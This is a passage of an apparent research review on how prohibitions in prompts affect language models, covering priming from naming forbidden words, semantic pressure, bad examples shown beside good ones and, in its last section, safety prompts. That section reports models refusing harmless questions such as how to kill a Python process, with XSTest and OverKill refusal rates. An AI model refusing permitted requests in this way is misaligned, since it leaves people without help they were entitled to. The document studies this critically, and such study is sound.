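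In the farm example, "sheep" could be more likely straight after the ban than 1,000 tokens later for reasons other than the ban itself. The model has just read an instruction to write about farm animals, which would make "sheep" likely even if nobody had mentioned it. It has also just read the word, and "sheep have four legs" might have raised the probability as much. There would be reason to attribute some of the rise to the ban only if neither of these explained all of it. If the ban works at all, its effect should be strongest when the model has just read it, so the rebound would mean that the topic and the mention together outweigh that effect.

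The comparison between distractors has a related problem, because the formula does not give each kind of distractor its own baseline. A passage about cows and pigs makes "sheep" a more natural next word than empty filler does, so semantic distractors might look worse even if the ban had the same effect in every case.

The study's "neutral" condition, as noted earlier, apparently doesn't mention the word. Mann and colleagues define a score for comparing this condition with the ban at each length, but they report no values for that score. The published rebound figures therefore cover only one of the four conditions needed to separate mention from negation, the prohibition that names the word. The study doesn't include a neutral mention or a prohibition that doesn't name the word.

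It is also unclear how often this rebound would produce a violation. A rise of 10 bits multiplies a probability by about 1,000, but a word that goes from one in ten million to one in ten thousand will still hardly ever appear. Five of the nine models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia, Bloom, OPT and GPT-NeoX) are base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions and process a ban only as more text to continue. The rebound in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B is more relevant to chatbots, although their results have the same problem with the baseline.

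### Does the ban itself ever raise the probability?

Research published in 2026 has not settled this. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* tests how a model responds to text it has not been told to avoid, but does not compare this with a ban. Ramnauth and Scassellati test a ban but not a neutral mention. A proper test would compare the two and keep the word at the same distance from the answer in both prompts.

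An older study, *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to showing that a ban can make the banned subject more common in written answers. The researchers told chatbots to avoid one subject and discuss a related one instead, such as British universities in place of American ones. OpenHermes-7B brought up the unwanted subject in 33% of its answers with no instruction and 36% with the ban, a rise of 3 points, give or take 1.3. The rate for the larger OpenHermes-13B stayed at 34%, while GPT-4's fell from 33% to 13%.

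In some of these conversations, the user had already asked about the forbidden subject, so it was in the context with or without the ban. The comparison in these cases is closer to one between a mention and a ban. A rise would be harder to attribute to a first mention, although the ban still mentions the subject again. Castricato and colleagues do not report these conversations separately from the others.

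Their scoring may also have made the ban look less effective than it was. They asked GPT-4 to judge whether each answer contained any direct or indirect mention of the subject. A chatbot that replies "Sorry, I can't discuss American universities" has followed the instruction but also mentioned the subject. Two of the researchers checked 200 answers and mostly agreed with GPT-4, but that shows only that they applied the question in the same way. Some of the 36% may have been polite refusals. Others were clearly failures, since the OpenHermes models often answered a direct question about the forbidden subject, then apologised and explained that they were not allowed to talk about it.

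## The view that prohibitions lose to answers that were already likely

Some words are hard to avoid because they are the obvious thing to say, like "Paris" after "The capital of France is". If the prompt forbids "Paris", the instruction has to shift nearly all the probability to answers the model would otherwise rarely give. On this view, most violations happen because the instruction shifts too little of that probability, and naming the forbidden word in the prompt makes little difference.

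The two views predict different patterns of violations. If naming a word causes most violations, they should also be common for words the model was otherwise unlikely to use. If most violations come from answers that were already likely, they should be concentrated in cases where the forbidden word was the natural answer.

The most direct evidence comes from Rana's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana first published them in January 2026 and attributed most violations to naming. After finding errors in the analysis, Rana issued a corrected version that reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

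### Semantic pressure and suppression

Rana assembled 2,500 prompts, each with a target word. Some are idioms, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___", and others ask for facts, such as the chemical symbol for gold. Another model, GPT-5.2, wrote common-sense prompts, such as "You use scissors to ___ paper". It also wrote more open-ended prompts, whose target words range from unlikely to almost certain.

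Each prompt appears once on its own and once with an instruction such as "Do not use the word 'book' in your answer." This gives three quantities:

- **P0**, or semantic pressure, is the probability of the target word without the instruction.
- **P1** is its probability with the instruction.
- **Suppression** is P0 − P1.

If "bush" has a probability of 0.90 without the instruction and 0.30 with it, suppression is 0.60. If a less obvious word rises from 0.05 to 0.20, suppression is −0.15, because the instruction made the word more likely. In the terms used earlier, P0 comes from the "no mention" condition and P1 from the prohibition that names the output, so suppression is the net effect with its sign reversed.

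Rana also had the model write 16 answers to each prompt with the instruction in place, 40,000 in all, and counted how many contained the forbidden word.

### How violations rise with pressure

The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers to the prompts with the lowest pressure and 44% of answers to those with the highest. Rana summarised the trend with a logistic curve:

probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0)

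The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When P0 is 0.5, the sum in brackets is −2.95 + 1.38 = −1.57, and σ(−1.57) is about 0.17. The table compares the curve with what the model would do if it ignored the instruction completely.

| P0 | Violations if the model ignored the instruction | Violations on the fitted curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 6% | 4 points |
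| 0.5 | 50% | 17% | 33 points |
| 0.9 | 90% | 39% | 51 points |

Violations are most common at high pressure, but the instruction also prevents the most violations there. At a P0 of 1, where the model would be certain to use the word without the instruction, the curve gives a violation rate of only 45%. So on average in this experiment, the model obeys the prohibition more often than not even when the forbidden word is the likely answer, though it obeys less often as pressure rises.

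The trend is well established for these prompts. The odds of a violation are about 16 times higher at a P0 of 1 than at a P0 of 0, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 20. Rana calculated this interval by resampling whole prompts, which matters because 16 answers to the same prompt are not independent.

But an upward trend is weak evidence of why the instruction fails. Suppose an instruction halved the probability of any word it named. The violation rate would then be 5% at a P0 of 0.1, 25% at 0.5 and 45% at 0.9, which is fairly close to the fitted curve. Almost any instruction that works imperfectly would fail more often on words that were already more likely. The trend shows that semantic pressure helps to predict violations, but it would look much the same if naming the word had weakened every instruction.

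At the low end, the curve seems to support the first view. It never falls below 5%, so for words with a P0 under about 0.06, it predicts more violations with the instruction than without it. This could be a sign of priming, or it could come from the shape of the curve, because a logistic curve can't reach zero and the fit depends on prompts at every level of pressure.

The curve also describes averages, and single prompts scatter widely around it. At a P0 of 0.9, the average rate is 39%, but many prompts rarely produce the word and many others nearly always do. A developer who measured the semantic pressure of one forbidden word would know roughly how risky words of that kind are, but not whether a particular instruction would work.

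### When the instruction takes hold

Rana compared prompts with similar P0 to find out how those that fail differ from those that succeed. A prompt counted as a failure if the model's top answer contained the forbidden word. Of the 2,500 prompts, 624 failed and 1,876 succeeded.

Among words that were equally likely before the instruction, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less when the model failed to avoid it than when it succeeded (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.65). For example, the probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.73 in a failure, but from 0.90 to 0.10 in a success.

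Much of this gap follows from how Rana sorted the prompts. If two words start at the same P0, and one of them is still the model's top answer after the instruction, that word will nearly always have the higher P1 and so, by definition, the lower suppression. A gap would appear whether the word stayed on top because of priming, a weak response to "do not" or anything else.

The size of the gap, 0.63, is more informative because it means that the instruction usually works well or hardly works at all. Rana therefore describes most failures as suppression that "never takes hold" in the model's final layers. If the instruction had roughly the same effect on every prompt, the forbidden word might end up just above the most likely alternative in failures and just below it in successes.

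### Evidence from inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. In each layer, attention heads can carry the effect of "do not use" to the point where the model answers. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Researchers think these networks hold much of what a model learned in training, such as the capital of France. The heads and the network both add their results to a running internal state, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token after the last layer.

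Rana used three methods to find where failures and successes diverge. The first, the logit lens, estimates what the model would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. It converts the internal state after that layer into word probabilities, as the model normally does after its last layer. With this method, the forbidden word's probability looks similar in failures and successes through most of the model, then diverges in layers 22 to 27.

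The logit lens can miss information that a model stores in its middle layers in a form the final conversion cannot read. For instance, the model might encode by layer 10 that "Paris" is forbidden, but the word's probability might not visibly change until layer 22. The late split shows where the outcome becomes readable, which may be well after the layers that determined it.

The second method splits the forbidden word's final score into the amount each part of each layer added or subtracted. In layers 22 to 27, the feed-forward networks raised the word's score more in failures than in successes, and attention lowered it less. This fits the second view well, since the feed-forward networks could be supplying the learned answer while attention carries the instruction against it.

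However, the sorting of the prompts matters here too. Failures are the prompts where the forbidden word's final score was high, and that score is the sum of these contributions, so some parts of the model must have raised it more or lowered it less. The method identifies those parts, but it does not explain why attention lowered the score less in those prompts. It also leaves out indirect effects, in which an early layer changes what a later one does.

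The third method, activation patching, tests cause and effect by intervening in the model. It works like this:

1. Run the prompt without the instruction and save the internal state after each layer.
2. Run it again with the instruction.
3. At one layer, replace the second run's state with the saved one, and let the model finish.
4. Measure how much the forbidden word's probability changes.

If the word becomes likely again, the replaced state was carrying the instruction's effect. A researcher can also copy the state from the run with the instruction into the run without it, to see whether the word becomes less likely. Rana found that both tests show the late layers, from around layer 20 onwards, carrying the instruction's effect.

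This is stronger evidence than the other two methods provide, but part of the result is guaranteed. After the last layer, the state at the final token completely determines the next token, so swapping that state must also swap the answer. The informative part is how early in the model a swap begins to work. Because Rana replaced the whole state, the test cannot show which attention heads or feed-forward units are responsible. It also does not explain why the instruction works for one forbidden word but not for another that was just as likely.

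### The withdrawn claim about priming

In the first version, Rana divided 504 violations into two types and attributed 87.5% of them to priming. In a priming failure (441 cases), naming the word supposedly activated it. In an override failure (63 cases), the instruction lowered the word's probability, but the feed-forward networks in the late layers raised it again.

A failure counted as priming if the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not", or if the instruction raised the word's probability. In one example, the model completed the idiom "By the ___" with "book" despite an instruction not to. It had paid nearly three times as much attention to "book" as to the negation (0.30 against 0.11). Rana took this as a sign of priming, though attention alone does not show that the instruction made "book" more likely.

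The flaw is that the attention pattern is no more common in failures than in successes, and if anything slightly less common. In the corrected version, 90% of failures and 93% of successes show it. By the original rule, at least 93% of the prompts where the model obeyed would also show priming. Based on the rounded percentages, about 24% of prompts with the pattern failed, compared with about 32% of those without it.

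The second condition has stronger support. The instruction raised the forbidden word's probability in 170 of the 624 failures and about 240 of the 1,876 successes.

| | Instruction raised the word's probability | Instruction did not raise it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 170 | 454 | 624 |
| Successes | about 240 | about 1,636 | 1,876 |
| Total | about 410 | about 2,090 | 2,500 |
| Share that failed | 41% | 22% | 25% |

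Prompts where the instruction made the forbidden word more likely failed nearly twice as often as the rest, so a rise in probability is a warning sign. But most of these prompts still succeeded, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.01, for example, leaves the word very unlikely. In 454 of the 624 failures (73%), the instruction did not raise the word's probability.

However, the 41% and 22% are not directly comparable. A word that starts at 0.95 has little room to rise, so most of the rises probably come from low-pressure prompts, where failures are rare. The 22% includes many high-pressure prompts that fail for the reason described in the second view. Comparing prompts at equal pressure would probably show a stronger link between rises and failures.

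Rana does find that at low pressure, the instruction raises the forbidden word's probability in failures. This is partly a selection effect, because a word that starts below 0.2 and ends up as the model's top answer has almost certainly become more likely. Still, something in the instruction caused the increase, and naming the word is an obvious possible cause. The first view may therefore explain many of the failures at low pressure, even if the second accounts for most failures overall.

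The correction also changed other results. In the first version, attention in the last layer suppressed the forbidden word more strongly in failures than in successes (−0.132 versus −0.048). In the corrected analysis, attention across the late layers suppressed it less strongly in failures. The violation rates in the first version were 9.1% at the lowest pressure and 46.3% at the highest.

One of the original examples is arithmetically impossible. For a prompt about Brazil's currency, the first version gives a suppression of 0.92 and a final probability of 0.82 for "Real". If that final probability is P1, P0 would have to be 1.74, but a probability can't exceed 1. Double counting may explain the error. The original method added the probability that an answer begins with "Paris" to the probability that it begins with "Paris.", although the first already includes the second. The corrected method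 avoids this by also requiring the word to end.

The patching figures in the first version are odd too. For prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8, replacing the state in layers 24 to 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07. Replacing the whole state at the end of the model should have restored that probability to at least 0.8. This would be a much larger increase, since the word appeared in fewer than half of the answers.

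Secondary pages still repeat the 87.5% figure. Rana's original advice to avoid naming forbidden words was also based on it. The first version presented that advice as following from its strongest finding, but it hadn't tested other wordings. The advice may still be right, but this study now provides little evidence for it.

### When nobody names the likely answer

Tasks where the prompt never contains the unwanted answer can also separate the two views. If the model still gives that answer, naming it can't be the cause.

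Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, studied such tasks with an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. In one, the model had to decode a word by shifting each letter back one place in the alphabet. Given "jogjefm", it decoded the letters of "infidel" correctly, then wrote "infield", a more common word. When counting a row of identical letters, it tended to answer with multiples of ten. When combining the initials of a list of words, it tended to write a familiar word instead of the correct one.

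Zhang and colleagues then added the words "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. They also fine-tuned a single layer of the model and tested it on answers that were not in the training examples.

| Task | Original accuracy | With the added instruction | After fine-tuning one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
| Decoding words | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
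| Forming acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

The added instruction contains no information about the correct answer, so the large gains in counting and acronyms suggest the model could already work out more correct answers than it gave. The gain in decoding is small enough to be chance. Fine-tuning helped more, but it may also have taught the model to do the tasks better. Zhang and colleagues checked this with two tasks, including three-digit multiplication, in which no answer is especially common. Fine-tuning improved those much less, which suggests it mainly made the model less biased toward common answers.

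They also used the logit lens to look for that pull inside the model. They ranked the possible answers by how likely the model was to give each one without the question, then compared this default ranking with the ranking at each layer when the model had the full question. In most layers, the two rankings were related for nearly every question or for almost none. So in Llama, too, the influence of likely answers shows up in particular layers.

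These results support the general claim that a likely answer can displace a correct one even when the prompt doesn't name it. They don't show how often this is why models break prohibitions. Counting errors and misread codes occur when a model works out an answer incorrectly, whereas a prompt that forbids "Paris" states exactly which word to leave out.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, test something closer to a prohibition. They gave models from the Qwen3.5 family familiar tasks with an unusual instruction, such as choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The instruction doesn't say which answer to avoid, though the correct one is among the options. To rule out failures caused by missing knowledge, they counted failures only on questions that the model answered correctly when asked normally.

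| Model size (billions of parameters) | Correct when asked normally | Still correct when told to answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70.2% | 95.7% |
| 2 | 81.1% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 80.7% |
| 9 | 92.8% | 25.1% |
| 27 | 95.0% | 4.2% |

These results are for reading comprehension questions written for middle-school students, averaged over three wordings of each instruction. The smallest models almost always gave the correct answer despite the instruction, as the second view predicts. But the largest model almost always followed the instruction, even though it was right most often and so probably gave the correct answer more probability than the smaller models did. A model that is good enough at following instructions can therefore follow one even when semantic pressure is high.

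The smallest models might also have failed because they didn't understand such an odd request. Farajidizaji and Raina point out that their measure does not show why a model fails. Larger models do not always do better, either. When models were told to give twice the correct answer to one set of arithmetic problems, the failure rate rose from 5.2% in the 9-billion-parameter model to 17.7% in the 27-billion-parameter one.

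This makes it risky to generalise from Rana's single model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct belongs to an older generation, but its size falls between those of the two Qwen3.5 models, and the failure rate dropped from 80.7% to 25.1% from one to the other. A somewhat larger or newer model could have a much lower curve.

### Longer answers and the missing neutral mention

Rana's prompts also ask for one word, which makes a prohibition unusually hard to obey. A model that can't say "bush" has no other good way to finish the proverb, whereas in longer text it can rephrase. The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues allowed descriptions of up to 30 words, and Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model than Rana's, mostly followed the rules once the prompt listed the forbidden words. With reasoning turned off, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B broke the rules in 75.3% of its descriptions without the list and 27.8% with it.

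The rates are not directly comparable with Rana's, because each Taboo card forbids five words as well as words with the same root. They do suggest that words people would naturally use are easier to suppress when the model has room to describe the thing in another way. But a long answer also gives a forbidden word more chances to appear. If a word had an independent 1% chance of appearing in each sentence, it would appear in about 18% of 20-sentence answers.

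More seriously, Rana has no neutral-mention condition. Without one, low suppression could mean that "do not" had little effect, or that it had a large effect that mentioning the word mostly cancelled out.

Suppose a forbidden word has a P0 of 0.60, a neutral mention would raise its probability to 0.85, and forbidding it brings this down to 0.55. The negation lowers the probability by 0.30, but the mention raises it by 0.25, so suppression is only 0.05 and the instruction appears to have had little effect. The 454 failures without a rise could include many such cases, so they can't all count as evidence against priming.

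Mentioning a word can do harm even when the word is already almost certain. A P0 of 0.95 leaves at most 0.05 to gain, but a rise to 0.99 increases the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. The negation would then have to overcome odds about five times as high.

The rises are ambiguous for a similar reason. Adding any sentence to a prompt changes the probabilities somewhat, so some of the 410 rises might have occurred if the instruction had forbidden an unrelated word. Separating these explanations would require two more versions of each of the 2,500 prompts, one that mentions the target word without forbidding it and one that forbids something else.

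## The view that bad examples teach when shown beside good ones

A rule such as "avoid filler phrases" leaves the model to decide which phrases count. Showing a good output beside a bad one can settle some of the doubtful cases, especially if the two are nearly identical, because whatever differs between them must be the fault. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) traces this idea to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on teaching concepts with "near misses", examples that only just fail to fit the concept.

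For the writing assistant, a prompt of this kind might read:

> Write a product update for our customers.
>
> Good: "Ultimately, customers want their parcels on time."
>
> Bad: "At the end of the day, customers want their parcels on time."
>
> "At the end of the day" is filler here, but it is fine when it refers to a time, as in "We collect parcels at the end of the day."

Showing a bad example beside a good one makes clear which words to drop, and explaining why keeps the model from also avoiding ordinary uses of the phrase. If this works, it prevents both priming and over-avoidance. But the prompt now contains the phrase twice, which is a drawback if mentioning a phrase makes the model more likely to use it.

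### Early results with task instructions

The first large tests used instructions that researchers had written for human workers. Such instructions often include examples of unwanted answers. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) tested them on GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, and on BART, a much smaller model fine-tuned on other tasks from the same collection. The paper scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer.

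Leaving out the bad examples raised GPT-3's score from 24 to 44 and BART's from 32 to 35. Yet people who judged the same instructions thought the bad examples were useful for two of the six kinds of task. A written list of things to avoid, with no examples, helped BART.

A 20-point loss is large, but it comes from a single comparison on a model released in 2020, and the bad examples also made the prompt longer. A loss after adding a bad example also doesn't prove that the example hurt because it was bad. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of correct examples while keeping the answers correct, and found that this could substantially lower accuracy, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks.

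A larger successor, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), found almost no effect. It fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on hundreds of tasks, once for each prompt format, and tested each version on 119 new tasks.

| Prompt format, in training and testing | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Task definition only | 45.0 |
| Definition, two good examples | 54.3 |
| Definition, four good examples | 53.5 |
| Definition, two good and two bad examples | 54.3 |
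| The same, with explanations | 52.6 |

According to the paper, bad examples help "a little bit", but its table shows no gain. Adding two more good examples instead did no better, so the tasks may already have been clear enough after the first two. When the version trained on two good examples was shown bad ones only at test time, its score fell to 53.5, a far smaller drop than GPT-3's.

### Right and wrong working side by side

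Later tests mostly used maths problems and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show the working as well as the answer. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a "wrong explanation" to each of four worked examples and tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT. They first compared several kinds of wrong explanation on GSM8K (school maths problems) and Bamboogle (factual questions that take more than one step to answer).

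| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Right working only | 69.2% | 40.8% |
| Plus working with a logical mistake | 76.0% | 45.6% |
| Plus working with its numbers or names jumbled | 79.6% | 53.6% |
| Plus working with its sentences jumbled | 78.8% | 52.8% |
| Plus working with unrelated numbers or names | 79.8% | 48.8% |
| Plus working from an unrelated story | 80.2% | 49.6% |

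Every kind of wrong explanation helped, which is hard to square with the idea that the contrast marks a boundary. If it did, the mistakes a person might really make should have helped the most, but they helped the least. The best result on GSM8K came from wrong explanations unrelated to the question, such as a story about a haircut in answer to a question about chocolates. The differences between the kinds of error are small enough that chance may explain some of them, but they don't suggest that near misses work better. The wrong explanations may have just made the model more careful, or the longer prompt may have helped.

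For their main test, Chia and colleagues jumbled the numbers and names automatically. Accuracy rose on all seven datasets, by 4 to 16 points over correct working alone. On three of these, correct working alone had done worse than examples with no working, which makes the gains look larger. Measured against the better baseline, the gain on ASDiv, an arithmetic dataset, falls from 13.6 points to 8.6.

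Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, ran a more careful version with seven models and four maths datasets, using real errors made by weaker models as the wrong answers. Each prompt had eight example questions, each followed by the right answer alone, a wrong answer and then the right one, or both answers plus an explanation of the error. The models then solved new problems, corrected wrong answers or judged whether an answer was right.

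Showing models wrong answers beside right ones, without explanations, worked better than showing right answers alone in 85% of all combinations of model, dataset and task. The average gain was 4.4 points for correcting answers but only 1.6 for solving new problems. This difference makes sense, since examples of errors are clearly useful for finding errors. Most bans are more like solving than correcting, because the user wants a good first draft.

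Alazraki and colleagues checked whether the gains came from the longer prompt by replacing the wrong answers with six more solved problems, which made the prompts about equally long. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K problems for six of the models.

| Model | 8 right answers | 14 right answers | 8 right and 8 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 63.1% | 64.3% | 60.5% |
| Command R+ | 69.7% | 77.2% | 79.9% |
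| Command R Refresh | 78.9% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Command R+ Refresh | 75.6% | 85.2% | 86.3% |
| Titan Text G1 Express | 29.7% | 30.4% | 34.7% |
| WizardLM | 91.3% | 92.0% | 91.5% |

They conclude that the benefit comes from the wrong answers rather than the length, because wrong answers won over 80% of comparisons across all tasks. In this table, wrong answers won three of six. Command R+ Refresh gained 10.7 points from wrong answers, but 9.6 from extra right ones. Wrong answers helped more on ASDiv and PRM800K, a harder set, where they won 11 of 14 comparisons, mostly by less than three points. Command R did worse on three of the four datasets, by as much as 7.5 points.

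Wrong answers seem to help a model solve a new problem about as much as additional right ones do, or slightly more. It is uncertain whether this holds for the leading models of 2026, because the seven models tested all date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest of them already solved over 90% of GSM8K, which left little room for any kind of example to help.

### Making the model judge the examples

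A model could read a labelled bad example without working out what is wrong with it. PACIT, a training method that Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PACIT*, based on the finding that students learn more from quizzes than from rereading, tries to prevent this. They fine-tuned models on Super-NaturalInstructions to answer in stages:

1. The prompt describes the task and usually gives one good and one bad example, in random order and without labels.
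2. The model writes which examples are correct.
3. It writes a fixed reminder to learn from the correct examples and avoid the mistakes in the wrong ones.
4. It answers the new question.

In one task, the model has to name the container an item comes in. The good example gives "box" for cereal and the bad one gives "cupboard". A cupboard also holds cereal, so the word "container" could cover both, but the two examples together show that the answer should be the packaging.

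Xue and colleagues compared PACIT with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, where the prompt supplied the labels. These are the scores on new tasks when the prompt included examples.

| Model | Labels supplied | PACIT |
|---|---|---|
| T5-770M | 45.08 | 46.66 |
| T5-3B | 51.08 | 52.11 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 50.71 | 53.53 |

The gains are modest and may not come from the bad examples. Both larger models gained more when the test prompt had no examples to judge, with T5-3B rising from 38.54 to 43.09, so some of the benefit must come from what the model learned in training. With examples in the prompt, T5-3B scored 51.29 when it judged them but skipped the reminder, so judging alone added only 0.2 points. Xue and colleagues did not train a version on good examples only, which would have shown whether the bad ones were needed.

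### Errors that stay behind the scenes

A model's errors can also improve a prompt that doesn't show them. In *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer half of each dataset and sorted the questions by whether it answered correctly. For each new question, they looked up the most similar question the model had failed, then found a correctly answered question similar to that one. The prompt contained only correct answers.

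They also tried showing an error directly, with one good example, one bad one and an instruction to learn from the first and avoid the mistakes in the second. The task in the last column below is to join the last letters of several words.

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP (arithmetic) | CommonsenseQA | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 81.8% | 73.6% | 41.8% |
| Two random good ones | 77.7% | 81.8% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
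| Two similar good ones | 73.1% | 81.8% | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| One similar good, one similar bad | 71.7% | 77.6% | 71.5% | 67.7% |
| One similar good, one chosen through an error | 78.6% | 83.7% | 75.2% | 76.5% |
| Two good ones chosen through errors | 77.4% | 84.1% | 75.9% | 83.3% |

On six of the seven datasets, the prompt with a visible error did worse than a prompt with no examples. However, two similar good examples also caused most of the loss on GSM8K, so the error accounts for only about 1.4 of the 6.6 points lost. On SVAMP and CommonsenseQA, replacing a good example with a bad one lowered the score by about 4 points.

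Liang and colleagues' result may not contradict that of Chia and colleagues, who used the same family of model, because the prompts differed. Chia and colleagues gave a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Liang and colleagues took the good and bad examples from different questions, so the model never saw what the failed answer should have been. Their result suggests that a bad example without its correction can do harm, but it is weaker evidence about matched pairs.

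Their own method did better, though less consistently than they claim. They report that it beats every alternative on all seven datasets, but this is true only if one picks the better of its two versions for each dataset. The version with one example chosen on the basis of errors beat two random good examples by less than a point on GSM8K and lost to them on CommonsenseQA.

*The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) introduces SMILE, a system that combines the two approaches for models that read images. SMILE stores a model's past errors with both the right and the mistaken answer. After the model makes a first guess at a new question, the system looks for earlier cases in which a similar guess was wrong. It adds these to the prompt as "tricky examples that were previously confused with the predicted answer", alongside ordinary good examples. The model therefore sees a past mistake only when it seems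 about to repeat it.

### Copying the example and ignoring the label

One objection to all of these prompts is that a model may ignore the word "bad" and imitate the bad example. Xue and colleagues found some evidence that models ignore such labels. Before the PACIT model answered, they replaced its judgements of the examples with random ones, so "cupboard" might be labelled correct. T5-3B scored 52.07 with random labels and 52.17 with true ones. Random labels made just as little difference to the ordinarily trained model. They had a larger effect during training, when they cut PACIT's score from 52.11 to 45.76.

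A model that ignores the label won't necessarily copy the bad answer. Xue and colleagues suspect that it may rely on its own sense of which example is right. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) replaced the working in every example with invalid reasoning, leaving no good example for contrast. According to Chia and colleagues, models did about as well as they did with valid reasoning. The models seem to have taken the step-by-step layout from the examples and done the reasoning themselves.

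Models can copy examples outright. *Contrast Matters* (2026) includes two prompts in which a model fine-tuned only with examples similar to the question repeated an example's translation word for word instead of translating the new sentence. A model trained on a mixture of similar and dissimilar examples translated the new sentence. Neither prompt contained a bad example, so they don't show whether a warning label would stop the copying.

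Maths problems are a poor test of this objection because they give the model little opportunity to copy a bad example. A miscalculation about the calories in a box of cookies doesn't fit a problem about snails, whereas "at the end of the day" fits into almost any draft. A better experiment would show the model a sentence containing that phrase labelled good, labelled bad and without a label, then count how often the phrase appears in new drafts. It would also need harmless tasks, such as the payment terms, to detect over-avoidance, which none of these studies measured.

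### Number, order and explanations

Adding more pairs does not clearly help. When Xue and colleagues went from one good and one bad example to two of each, scores fell by 0.7 to 1.4 points in three of four comparisons. They changed the number of good and bad examples together, so either could have caused the drop.

We don't yet know whether the order of the examples matters, because each study fixed or shuffled the order instead of testing it. The 2021 instructions put bad examples before good ones, and GPT-3 did badly. Alazraki and colleagues also put the wrong answer first, but most of their models improved. Chia and colleagues put the wrong answer last and also saw gains.

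In Alazraki and colleagues' experiments, leaving out explanations of the errors gave better results in 88% of cases. The models could apparently work out the errors for themselves. Four annotators rated 300 of the models' own explanations of why an answer was right or wrong, from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The average was 0.98 after prompts with unexplained errors, 1.01 after prompts with explained errors, and 0.68 after prompts with right answers only. In Super-NaturalInstructions, the score also fell when explanations were added, from 54.3 to 52.6, although those explanations covered the good examples too.

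This may not carry over to bans on wording. A wrong sum and its correction contain everything needed to find the mistake, but the two sentences about parcels don't show whether the user objects to "at the end of the day" everywhere or only as filler. A model that wrongly assumes the user objects everywhere could avoid the phrase even in notices about closing times.

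## The view that prohibitions spread to harmless requests

Suppose a bank tells its chatbot not to advise customers on which shares to buy. One customer asks what a share is, and another asks how to share an account with a spouse. Neither request breaks the rule, but the first is on the same topic as the forbidden advice and the second also contains the word "share". On the fourth view, refusing requests like these is the worse failure. The rule may stop the few requests the bank wanted to block, but the chatbot also turns away people with ordinary questions.

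Most of the evidence comes from safety prompts, which tell a model to avoid harmful content in general. They seldom name one specific output.

### The same questions with and without a safety prompt

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. It also contains 200 unsafe questions, written by changing a few words in the safe ones, so that "a Python process" might become "a person".

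They put these questions to two open models of the time, each with and without a safety prompt. The safety prompt for Mistral-7B-Instruct was the short guardrail prompt its developer recommended, which included an instruction to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". The one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was Meta's original system prompt, which was longer but contained a similar list. The researchers read every answer and recorded any full or partial refusals. A partial refusal might begin with a claim that killing time at an airport is unsafe, then list ways to pass the time there.

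| Model and prompt | Safe: full refusal | Safe: partial | Unsafe: full refusal | Unsafe: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B, guardrail prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2, no prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2, original prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

With the guardrail prompt, Mistral's full refusals rose from two to 24 of the 250 safe questions. It also refused most of the unsafe questions, up from about a quarter, and many developers would accept that trade.

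The trade-off was much worse for Llama 2. The model never fully complied with an unsafe question even without the prompt, so the prompt could barely improve its safety. With the prompt, its full refusals of safe questions rose from 35 to 95. Meta later stopped recommending the prompt, partly in response to an early version of these results.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison on eight models. The models refused an average of 37.2% of the same 250 safe questions with a safety prompt and 20.5% without one. On 300 new safe questions containing harmful words, they refused an average of 29.6% with the prompt and 14.7% without it. Every model refused more often with the prompt on both sets.

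The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Shi and colleagues report that Mistral-7B refused 44.8% of the 250 questions with its guardrail. Röttger and colleagues found 18.8%, even counting partial refusals, with what appears to be the same model and prompt. One difference is that Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the answers. Both sets of questions were designed to provoke false refusals, so these percentages don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests in ordinary use.

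### Lexical overfitting

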